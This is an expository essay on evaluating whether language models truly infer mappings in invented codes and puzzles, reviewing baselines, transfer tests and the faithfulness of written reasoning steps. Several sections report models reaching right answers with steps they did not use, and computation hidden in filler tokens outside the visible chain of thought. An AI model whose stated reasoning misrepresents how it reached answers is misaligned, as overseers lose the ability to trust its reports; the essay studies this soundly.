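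Because the code is invented, the model has no memorized key that could conflict with a new one, so the tester can change the code and compare the model's answers to two prompts. In the original digit code, bax is 4 and gup is 8. Swapping these values changes two of the examples to "gup fep = 42" and "pid vab bax = 518" and leaves the other two unchanged. The test item "gup bax dof" now means 486 instead of 846. A model that answers 846 to the first prompt and 486 to the second must be getting the values from the examples, because nothing else has changed. A model that guessed would be very unlikely to give both answers.

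This control doesn't depend on the model's willingness to abstain, and a model that has the mapping can score 100% in both versions. It also works with words. If the tester changes only the key and keeps the same message list, the model's prior expectations about the messages stay the same.

### What a simple program would score

Some tests are easier than they look because a few lines of code can pass them without finding the rule. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) compared language models with such programs. They randomly generated artificial languages, each defined by a small machine that reads a string of the letters a, b and c one letter at a time. The machine moves among three internal states as it reads, and its final state determines whether it accepts the string.

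One task shows the model 30 letters, each followed by a 1 if the machine accepts the string so far and a 0 if it does not. The final digit is missing and the model has to supply it. The researchers illustrate the format with a shorter string and a language that accepts any string with an even number of a's:

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

There are six a's, so the missing digit is 1. A 4-gram model can find this digit without counting. It takes the last three characters, "a0a", finds where they occurred earlier, and copies the character that came next, which is also 1. If the three characters have not occurred before, it tries again with the last two. A 6-gram model does the same starting from five characters.

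In the other task, the model gets 30 strings that the machine accepts and has to complete a new one so that the machine accepts it too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tasks. The language models' scores come from the better of two basic prompts, neither of which explained the kind of rule involved.

| Method | Missing digit | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Search through every possible three-state machine | 96.4 | 100.0 |
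| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Best language model on the task | 88.7 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Always the same digit, or random letters | 68.9 | 53.3 |

The 88.7% score is less impressive when compared with the other rows. Always giving the more common digit scores 68.9%, and the 4-gram program beats every language model on both tasks. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the machine.

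Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot generalise to entirely novel language problems is too strong, given their own further tests. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine produced the digits, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the missing-digit task, matching the exhaustive search. It could evidently infer the particular machine from the examples once told what kind of rule to look for. On string completion, it reached 87.5% with the most helpful description, slightly below the 4-gram program. The researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages, and newer models may do better without the hint.

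The comparison is more useful item by item, because the overall score mixes items that test a language's rule with items that can be answered without it. In one language, a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine accepts a string if its total is divisible by three. Short patterns are enough to answer five ninths of the items. For example, an a never changes the digit, and a b or c after a 1 always gives 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that described the machine as a house with three rooms, got 93.5% of those items right and only 43.8% of the rest. In the 60 written explanations examined, the model never identified the rule as one about sums.

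For a cipher, a useful baseline program might copy the decoded form of any word that appears in the examples and fill the gaps with the most common English words of the right length. For the encoded reviews, a program could count how often each swapped word appears in favourable and unfavourable examples, then label a new review by whether more of its words appeared mostly in favourable or unfavourable ones. If that program also scored several points higher with a fixed key than with random replacement, then the gap Fang and colleagues found could arise without any decoding. The tester can then report the model's score on the items the program gets wrong.

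### Plain and recoded versions of the same task

The controls so far test whether a model could succeed without the mapping. Giving the model the same task in ordinary symbols helps to explain its failures. If it can't add 307 and 42 in ordinary digits, its failure to add them in the novel encoding is not evidence that it can't use the encoding.

Ma and colleagues call the fall in accuracy from the plain version to the recoded one "memory dependence". A large fall suggests that the model relied on familiar symbols, whereas a large gap between a fixed key and random replacement in the encoded reviews suggests that the model learned something.

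For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 0.42 when the researchers swapped the digits and 0.11 when they swapped the operators, such as the plus sign. They conclude that models memorise particular numbers more than operations. But a calculation usually contains more digits than operators, so swapping the digits also gives the model more symbols to translate. The researchers also drew the replacement symbols from ordinary letters and digits, so a 3 in the recoded problem could stand for a 7, and some of the loss may come from this misleading overlap.

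The gap can't exceed the plain score, so it also depends on how well the model did on the ordinary calculations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 on those and had a gap of 0.35 with swapped digits, so it got almost nothing right in code. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a version tuned for mathematics, had a plain score of only 0.21 and a gap of 0.08 when asked to work step by step. Because its plain score was so low, the smaller gap is weak evidence of better abstraction.

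A model can improve on the recoded task while the gap between its ordinary and recoded scores widens. When asked to work step by step, GLM-4-9B, a small model, raised its score on the ordinary calculations from 0.34 to 0.46 and its average on the recoded ones from 0.15 to 0.22. Its gap for swapped digits widened from 0.26 to 0.30 because its ordinary score rose more than its swapped-digit score. Ma and colleagues read wider gaps like this as a sign that written steps may reinforce memorised patterns. But the model also solved more of the recoded problems, and a tester who reports only the gap would hide that improvement.

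Recoding can make a task harder for people too. Ma and colleagues gave some of the recoded problems to computer science undergraduates, who got 97% right on a task with strings of bits and 47% on a more complex task with strings of text. The low score on the second task suggests that a model could fail it for reasons other than reliance on memory.

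## Asking for the rule and testing it on unseen symbols

A tester who wants to know whether a model has a mapping can ask for it. In the invented digit code, the answer "846" involves only three of the ten symbols, while the stated key covers all ten and is far harder to guess. The tester can also use the key to predict how the model should decode messages it has not seen, and to catch a wrong rule that happened to give the right answer.

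A model may state a key it does not use, as GPT-4o did with its letter tables, or decode well by a process it can't describe. The tester therefore needs both the stated key and a set of decoded messages. These should preferably come from separate conversations, because a model that has just written out the key can refer to it while decoding.

An evaluator can then compare the model's stated key with its answers, and both with the true key. Suppose a model's stated key gives fep as 3 and rux as 2, the reverse of the true key. If the model decodes "fep rux" as 32, its answer follows the stated key. If it gives the correct answer, 23, the stated key does not describe what it did.

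### Intended and unintended rules in ConceptARC

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with answers using visual puzzles instead of ciphers. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a test with 480 items built around 16 simple ideas such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". Each item shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

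The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text version encoded each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number standing for a colour. Blue was 1 and yellow was 4, but the size of the numbers had no meaning in the puzzles.

Each model had to give the new grid and state the rule in words. Working from text with a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude's score would have been 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong layout had counted. People in an earlier study, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0%. The models did far worse when they were given images instead of text.

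The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. For all three models, they sorted rules from runs in which the model could also use Python, which changed the scores slightly. The table shows the percentage of correct grids and how the rules given with those grids were classified.

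| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one. In the runs without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, unintended rules alone accounted for 22.4%. People rarely gave unintended rules, but the comparison is not quite fair because they saw colours and so could not have been misled by the numbers. Nobody has tested people on the number version.

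The paper's appendix also sorts the rules that came with wrong grids, which makes it possible to work out how often each kind of rule led o3 to the right answer:

| o3's stated rule | Items | Correct grids | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 | 35% |

The researchers could not classify the rules for the other three items. A correct grid was about twice as likely when o3 stated the intended rule as when it did not, so a correct grid raises the chance that o3 had stated the intended rule from 57% to 73%. That is modest evidence, and reading the stated rule adds a good deal to what the grid shows. The unintended rules all fitted the demonstrations, but almost half of them came with a wrong grid.

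### Reading quantities into colour numbers

One puzzle shows several coloured objects, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the test. Gemini's rule treated the colour numbers as quantities, although they are arbitrary labels. If the designers had numbered the colours differently, the same rule could have removed different objects from the same picture.

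The mistake does not always lead to a wrong answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers and return the second smallest of them. Gemini gave a very similar rule, and both models produced the correct grid. A tester who looked only at the grids would have concluded that both models had worked out to return the middle colour.

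Beger and colleagues later ran a direct check on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten numbers with punctuation marks and other signs (0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark) and tested the model twice on each of two public puzzle sets from the same family. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in the other. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%.

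They conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the usual numbers, meaning that training on such puzzles has made its skill depend on that notation. The result is consistent with this, but they tried only one set of replacement signs. It may also arise because rows of punctuation split into awkward tokens, or because the signs carry distracting meanings from computer code. Testing several random sets of signs, and a version that changes only which number stands for which colour, would help separate these explanations.

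### How far to trust the stated rules

Sorting the rules would reveal little if they had nothing to do with the models' grids, so the researchers checked whether each grid, right or wrong, was what the stated rule would produce. For text input, the grid matched the rule in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, leaving out replies with no usable rule or grid. This is good evidence that the rules describe the answers, but it does not prove that the models used the rules to produce them, because a model could settle on a grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

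Sorting the rules also takes judgement. Four team members independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The models varied more. Each model attempted 48 items three times, and its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of them. One stated rule is therefore only a sample of what a model may do, so a tester should ask more than once.

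Scores on ARC-type puzzles have risen greatly since these runs, and Beger and colleagues note that reasoning models now exceed human performance on ARC-AGI-1. The figures for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not show how often a current model relies on unintended rules. Higher scores don't show this either, because an unintended rule can also produce a correct grid.

### When stating and applying come apart

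People who can define a concept can usually use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may not rule those out. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

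The researchers asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing between two options.

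A correct key for an invented code is better evidence than a correct definition of a rhyme scheme. A model may be repeating a definition it has read many times, but it has to work out a new, randomly drawn key from the examples. Stating the key correctly still doesn't show that the model then uses it.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, separated the two stages with 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In the first problem of one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory does something similar with ceramic blanks. The model had to write a formula for the egg problem, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the blanks.

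Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 had similar scores on the second problem when asked directly, 91.6% for the 32B model and 90.2% for the 8B. They differed more when they had to find a formula and apply it, scoring 86.9% and 72.0%. The 32B model wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly. When the researchers greatly extended the range of the numbers, it applied only 90 correctly. The formulas had not changed, so the extra failures may be mostly arithmetic errors. A test of decoding can avoid these by requiring no arithmetic.

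In another experiment, Qwen3-32B was given a step-by-step rule for adding two numbers and asked to write down every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of those. In the other 66, it may have added in its usual way, or followed the rule and made a mistake writing down the steps. So a correct sum was weak evidence that the model had used the rule. A model has less to fall back on with an invented code, because there is no usual way of reading it.

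In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long interactive tasks governed by hidden rules, leading models succeeded almost every time when given the rules, but much less often when they had to discover them.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, measured both stages in a text game. The player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon, and accounts of earlier fights contain enough information to work out which weapon that is. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and its role determines the colour. The researchers asked each model to explain the rule, scored the explanation from 0 to 2, and separately measured how efficiently the model won. For a win on try t, when trying every option would take n tries, the efficiency is:

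efficiency = (n/t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

With nine options, a player who wins on the first try scores 1, on the third try 0.25, and on the ninth try 0. The researchers multiplied the average efficiency by the share of games won.

The correlation between explaining the rule and playing well was 0.54 across six models and eight tasks, and 0.85 for seven people. People who missed the rule generally played badly, but some models played fairly well while scoring close to zero for their explanations. Zheng and colleagues think these models may be copying weapons from the earlier accounts. In support of this, scores in one task rose and fell with the chance of winning by picking at random from the weapons already mentioned. But a model could also be using a rule it can't put into words, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

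The researchers also varied how many accounts they gave two of the models. On several tasks, performance improved until there were just enough accounts to identify the rule, then levelled off, even when the researchers doubled the number. Copying would not obviously produce that pattern, so these models probably inferred some of the rules.

### Stating a rule learned from examples alone

The clearest evidence that a model can state a rule it was never told comes from training rather than prompting. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on inputs and outputs of 19 hidden functions, such as x + 14 and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name. A training example might show that one function turned 19 into 6, but no example included a function's definition.

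Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to define the functions, with no examples in the prompt and no written steps. It could define most of the simple ones, although it struggled with more complex combinations of multiplication and addition. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it had only seen examples that went from input to output.

A model might answer "x + 14" fairly often whichever function it is asked about, so the researchers measured how often it gave that definition for the other functions and used this as a baseline. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right 1 time in 19 on average. When codes come from a small set, such as the 25 shift ciphers, testers can likewise compare the rule a model states for one prompt with the rules it states for others.

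*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related 2025 finding that models trained to choose risky options could report "I am risky". Training can evidently teach a model a rule that it can describe without being trained to describe it.

A model can also learn a rule that it describes badly. In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a mixture of two unnamed functions. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when it had to pick the two functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than the baseline. A tester who relied on those choices would have underestimated what the model had learned.

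These results do not carry over directly to codes in a prompt. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt than it had after training, although they did not let it write out its reasoning, and newer models would probably do better. The functions were also simple. A model has already learned what "add 14" means and only has to connect it with a new name, whereas a random table of ten symbols matches nothing it has learned.

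### Why no set of tests is complete

A model's answers can agree with a rule on every item so far and depart from it on the next. Barman and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus" that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit quus as well as plus, so those answers alone can't show whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5.

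They conclude that success on a fixed set of items does not show that a model has a rule. The same is true of the tests they propose, which are also finite. A tester can't exclude every strange alternative but can exclude the ones a model might plausibly use, and the digit code has one that is easy to miss.

The prompt gives four examples: "rux lom jat = 307", "bax fep = 42", "pid vab gup = 518" and "dof keb = 69". The tester means each symbol to be a digit. But each could also stand for a fixed amount, as number words do in English, with rux for 300, bax for 40 and gup for 8. A numeral would then be the sum of its parts. Because each symbol appears only once, this reading fits all four examples. Some test items can't tell the two readings apart:

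| Item | Symbols as digits | Symbols as fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| bax keb | 49 | 49 |
| rux vab jat | 317 | 317 |
| gup bax dof | 846 | 108 |
| gup rux vab | 831 | 318 |

A model with the wrong rule would get "bax keb" and "rux vab jat" right. If the tester also asked it to state the key, the answer "rux means 300" would expose the error at once.

### Transfer tests for the digit code

In a transfer test, the model must use what it has inferred in a way the examples did not show. A model can fail each of the following tests for a different reason, so the tester should score them separately.

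The simplest test items are new combinations of known symbols. "rux vab jat" and "gup rux vab" are both new, but the second also moves every symbol to a new position. A model that handles only items of the first kind has probably tied its symbols to positions. Longer numerals, such as "keb jat vab fep rux" for 97123, test whether the rule holds beyond the length of the examples. Adding the example "rux gup = 38" would rule out the reading in which each symbol stands for a fixed amount, since that reading gives 308. This would make the test fairer, but the test would no longer show which reading the model would otherwise use.

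In the reverse direction, the tester gives a plain number and asks for the code, so 275 should become "fep jat pid". A model that took rux to mean 300 could not encode 275, because it would have no symbol for 200. For codes that stand for words, this test also makes guessing harder, since knowing English helps a model complete a half-decoded word but not produce a string of nonsense. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, could decode a nonsense text that it failed to encode.

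Testing the reverse direction matters most when a model has learned the code in training, because models trained on statements in one order often can't answer questions in the other, a failure known as the Reversal Curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their model avoided this failure because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert them, which isn't true of an arbitrary table. When the examples are in the prompt, the model can see both sides of each pair, so a failure would more likely mean that it has trouble producing the symbols. The test is useless for rot-13, because encoding and decoding are the same operation.

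Changing the key tests whether the model can revise part of a mapping without altering the rest. The tester keeps the four examples and adds that fep and keb have now swapped meanings. "Fep vab keb" is then 912 instead of 219, while "rux jat" is still 37. A model that answers 219 has ignored the change or failed to apply it. One that also starts to get "rux jat" wrong may be unable to change some entries without disturbing others. This test is harder than a fresh prompt with new examples, where the model can infer the new key from scratch.

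Applying two codes in sequence tests whether the model can use the result of one mapping as the input to another. Suppose a second code writes gup as "mip", bax as "tor" and dof as "sul". The message "tor sul mip" then becomes "bax dof gup", which is 468. The tester should first measure each code separately. If the model correctly decodes 95% of messages in each code and its errors are independent, it should get about 90% right when it has to apply both. A much lower score would mean that it can apply each mapping but has trouble combining them. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned function after another, even though it had been trained on such combinations of other functions.

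Unseen symbols are a fair test only if a rule determines what they mean. The digit code's key is random, so the tester has to build a different code, with ten symbols that follow a pattern:

| | a | e | i | o | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | ba = 0 | be = 1 | bi = 2 | bo = 3 | bu = 4 |
| k | ka = 5 | ke = 6 | ki = 7 | ko = 8 | ku = 9 |

The prompt says that each symbol is a different digit and gives three examples: "bo ka bi = 352", "be bu = 14" and "ki ba = 70". These cover seven symbols and leave out ke, ko and ku. A model that infers that changing b to k adds five can decode "ku ke ko" as 968. A model that has only memorised a table of the seven symbols can still decode "ki bo" as 73, but it must guess the missing ones.

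Because only three digits are left, a guess would be right one time in six, so a single success proves little. A model that guessed would get three such codes right about once in 216 tries. The codes should differ in their letters and in the size of the step, or the model could reuse the pattern from an earlier one. The tester should also assign the vowels to the digits in a random order, because in the version above a model could fill the gaps just by listing a, e, i, o and u in order, without comparing the two rows.

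## Checking whether the written steps and internal states carry the mapping

Transfer tests show whether a model can use a mapping on new messages, but not whether it reached its answers through the steps it wrote. Evaluating those steps involves checking separately whether they are correct and whether the answer depends on them.

In the invented digit code, "gup bax dof" means 846. Suppose a model writes "gup = 8, bax = 4, dof = 6" and answers 846. Every step is correct, but the model may have reached 846 before writing any of them. If it instead writes "gup = 8, bax = 4, dof = 9" and answers 849, the last step is wrong, but the answer follows from it. A tester can check the steps against the key, but to find out whether the answer depends on them, the tester usually has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

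### Four tests of the steps

The easiest test is to have a script check each symbol against the key. The tester asks the model to write one line per symbol in a fixed format, such as "gup = 8", so that the script can read the reply. This also works for shift ciphers. The script should confirm that the lines cover every symbol in the message and no others. It should report both the share of correct symbols and the share of replies without errors, because a reply with one wrong line out of eight still has most of the mapping right.

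The script can then join the digits from the steps and compare them with the final answer. Replies with wrong steps are the useful ones here, because a right answer after a wrong step must have come at least partly from something other than the written steps. GPT-4 often gave such answers in the 2024 shift-cipher study, but there it could use its knowledge of English to correct a word. A model can't correct a random numeral this way, and replacing one wrong digit with a different one at random would give the right digit only one time in nine.

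A strong model may make too few mistakes for this comparison, so the tester can introduce one. They take the model's own steps, change "bax = 4" to "bax = 7", delete the answer and have the model continue from there.

| What the model does next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers 876 | It used the altered step |
| Answers 846 without comment | It got the digit from somewhere else |
| Corrects the step, then answers 846 | It checked the step against the examples |
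| Gives some other answer | The edit disrupted it |

Corrections are hard to interpret because a model that notices the false step and sensibly returns to the examples gives the same answer as a model that never used the steps. The tester should count corrections separately. Some runs should also contain a harmless edit, such as "bax means 4", to show how often editing alone changes the answer.

A tester needs access to a step to alter it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that leading closed models do not show their built-in reasoning in plain text. If the provider allows it, a tester can switch that reasoning off and ask the model to write its steps in the reply, but the results then apply only to the model with its built-in reasoning off.

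Finally, the tester can remove the steps by asking for the answer alone. If accuracy falls, the model needed to write something, though perhaps not those particular steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models can use filler, a fixed run of tokens unrelated to the question, to do extra computation before they answer. The tester should therefore also run a version that replaces the steps with filler of about the same length. The difference in accuracy between the filler and the real steps shows how much the content of the steps matters.

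If removing the written steps does not lower accuracy, the model can apply the mapping without them. This supports the claim that it has the mapping, but also means the steps were unnecessary. The model may still use the steps when it writes them, so altering one step and removing them all can give different results. Three-digit numerals are probably too easy for the removal test. Messages that pass through two codes in sequence are better, because the model has to hold the result of the first code while it applies the second.

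### Models trained on the wrong steps

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose the steps it learns to write. Two studies did this with small models trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. Their results show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it happens in commercial models.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The steps in the training data came from A*, a standard search program that can log each square it considers. A second program could replay a model's steps and catch illegal ones, such as entering a wall. Some models learned from correct steps, some from solutions alone, and some from steps that belonged to a different maze.

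Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, made a similar comparison with models of 124 million parameters. They used computer-generated school mathematics problems in which each quantity may depend on several others. They trained the models on problems of up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones. In one further version, they scrambled only roughly the first fifth of the text of each set of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

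| Steps the model learned to write | Mazes | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |
| Correct steps | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Steps from another problem | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| Correct steps with a scrambled beginning | not tested | 99.9 | 83.9 |

In the mazes, steps from another problem helped as much as correct ones. The models wrote well-formed steps unrelated to the maze they were solving. None of those steps passed the check, but the models then gave a correct path 83% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that steps help because they are consistent in form, whether or not they are correct. Alternatively, any extra text may give a model more room to compute, as filler does.

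The mathematics results do not support a general rule of this kind. Models with borrowed steps did slightly worse than models that wrote no steps. On the longer problems, both scored close to the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. Many correct answers came with borrowed steps only because models could solve most of the shorter problems without steps.

The scrambled steps never passed the check, because part of each reply was unreadable, but they helped as much as clean steps did. A check that rejects a whole reply for one bad line would therefore reject useful steps, which is another reason to score each symbol separately.

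A symbol-by-symbol check would immediately reveal borrowed steps, because they would decode the wrong message. A model whose steps are usually right is harder to assess.

### Right answers with unsound steps

Puduppully and colleagues also examined the model that had learned only from correct steps. On problems of 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. In 352 of those 750 cases, the checking program could not parse the steps. Counting only the other 398 as invalid would lower the share at 23 operations to about 17%, still far above the 0.5% at 15.

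The model made no arithmetic errors in these 750 replies, and 384 of them passed every check that did not require reading the problem. Nearly all of those 384 still used a wrong quantity in some step. The researchers give the example of a problem about manatees in which two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one still gets the right total.

For an encoding, a tester therefore cannot check the steps only against one another. The lines "gup = 8, bax = 5, dof = 6" are consistent with the answer 856, so the tester can find the mistake only by comparing them with the key.

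The maze models showed a similar decline on harder problems. In a separate experiment, 88% of correct paths had valid steps on mazes as difficult as those used in training, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. A tester should therefore check the steps on the longest messages that the claim covers, because good steps on three-digit numerals do not guarantee good steps on 12-digit ones.

Further training can also make a model's answers more accurate while making its written steps less valid. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers regardless of the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues applied this kind of training to their maze models. One model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%. For a model trained on another type of maze, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and that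 share stayed at 97% to 98%.

Letter shifts show more directly how a model can write the wrong steps and still give the right answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on two operations, rot-13 and moving the first letter of a string to the end. Each task combined two operations, and the model wrote the string after the first operation before giving its answer. Applied to APPLE, rot-13 gives NCCYR, and moving the first letter then gives CCYRN. In the opposite order, the first operation gives PPLEA, but the answer is still CCYRN.

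Some models were trained on only one order of the two operations and then tested on the other. All of their answers were right, but none of their steps matched the expected ones. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a sign that the steps were unfaithful. But applying rot-13 before the move also gives CCYRN, and the models may well have done that. They did not follow the requested order, which is a different fault from writing steps they did not use. A script that compares the steps with a single reference solution cannot distinguish these faults.

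Other models were trained on every combination except rot-13 applied twice, which should return the original word. They always wrote the first string correctly, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right. According to the researchers, the models carried on with the most similar task from training, which for APPLE would again give CCYRN. The models generally learned new combinations quickly once these made up about 0.015% of the training data.

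Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they further trained two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Their conclusion that reasoning in steps is a "brittle mirage" is still too broad for current commercial models, which have had far more varied training. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* repeats an example from the research, in which a Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The reporter tried the same question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly. A single question is weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models make the same mistake.

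The gap also appears in models that people use. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and graduate students with competition experience examined the reasoning. On 146 problems that required a definite answer, the models gave 117 correct answers, and the graders found the reasoning sound in 58 of those, or 49.6%. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

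The graders required every step to follow from earlier ones without a gap. A model that spotted a pattern in a few cases and gave the right answer without proving it would fail, even though its answer might still depend on the work it showed. The nearest equivalent in a decoding test is a model that decodes half a message correctly and guesses the rest. A tester should record such a reply separately from one with false steps, because the correctly decoded half is evidence of the mapping.

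In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) reports even higher rates of flawed reasoning for three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed steps. In an illustrative example, a model calculating 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but still reaches the correct answer, 12, because it also gets the multiplication wrong.

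The scoring makes these percentages hard to interpret. Three language models judged each step, scoring it 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani called a solution flawed if its average was below 0.8. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a six-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.83 and counts as sound. The percentages therefore depend on how many steps each tested model writes, and they are not the share of correct answers that contain a wrong step. Advani also measured how well the judges agreed with one another on 500 steps and found an agreement of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This check would not reveal an error that all the judges shared.

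### When the steps do the work

Written steps can still help a model reach the right answer. In the mathematics study, learning to write correct steps raised accuracy on 20-operation problems from 18% to 83%. Borrowed steps produced no gain, so the content of the correct ones must have mattered. The researchers say explicitly that their results do not mean steps are unimportant. GPT-4 could hardly decode shift ciphers when Prabhakar and colleagues had it print asterisks in place of letters.

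Newer models also do better when they write out their steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* includes a trial of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students. With its built-in reasoning switched off, the model solved 39.4% of the problems. It solved 60.6% when the researchers asked it to write out its steps in the reply.

In the HMMT trial, the model scored about two thirds as high without the written steps as with them, on problems far harder than looking up three symbols. A current model may therefore not need written steps to decode "gup bax dof", even if it always provides them. The trial also didn't test filler text in place of the steps, so some of the 21-point gain could come from having extra text rather than from what the steps contained.

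Experiments that alter a model's written steps have given mixed results. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which answers often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed steps. This is compatible with the gains above if models rely on written steps mainly for problems they cannot solve without them. To test this with a code, the tester can alter steps at several levels of difficulty, such as single symbols, long numerals and two codes in sequence. If the answer follows the altered step only at the harder levels, the model depends on the written steps to apply the mapping at those levels but not at the easier ones.

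### Can a model judge the steps?

Advani used language models as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. A judge is useful here only if it detects when a correct answer has a wrong justification, which is easy to miss because the answer looks fine.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model wrote a right answer with a deliberately wrong justification, then judged what it had written. Agreement between the two stages averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, as it is for a yes-or-no judgment, this corresponds to agreement in 79% of cases.

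The models' scores varied widely, with GPT-4o at 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.33 and GPT-5 at −0.05. A low score may mean that the model overlooked the flaw or that it never wrote a flawed justification. The researchers also warn that a tendency to say yes could affect the scores, so GPT-4o's perfect score does not show that it is the best judge. Each test had an average of about 33 cases per model, which is too few to rank the models precisely. On a related test with incomplete justifications, the average score was −0.08, no better than chance.

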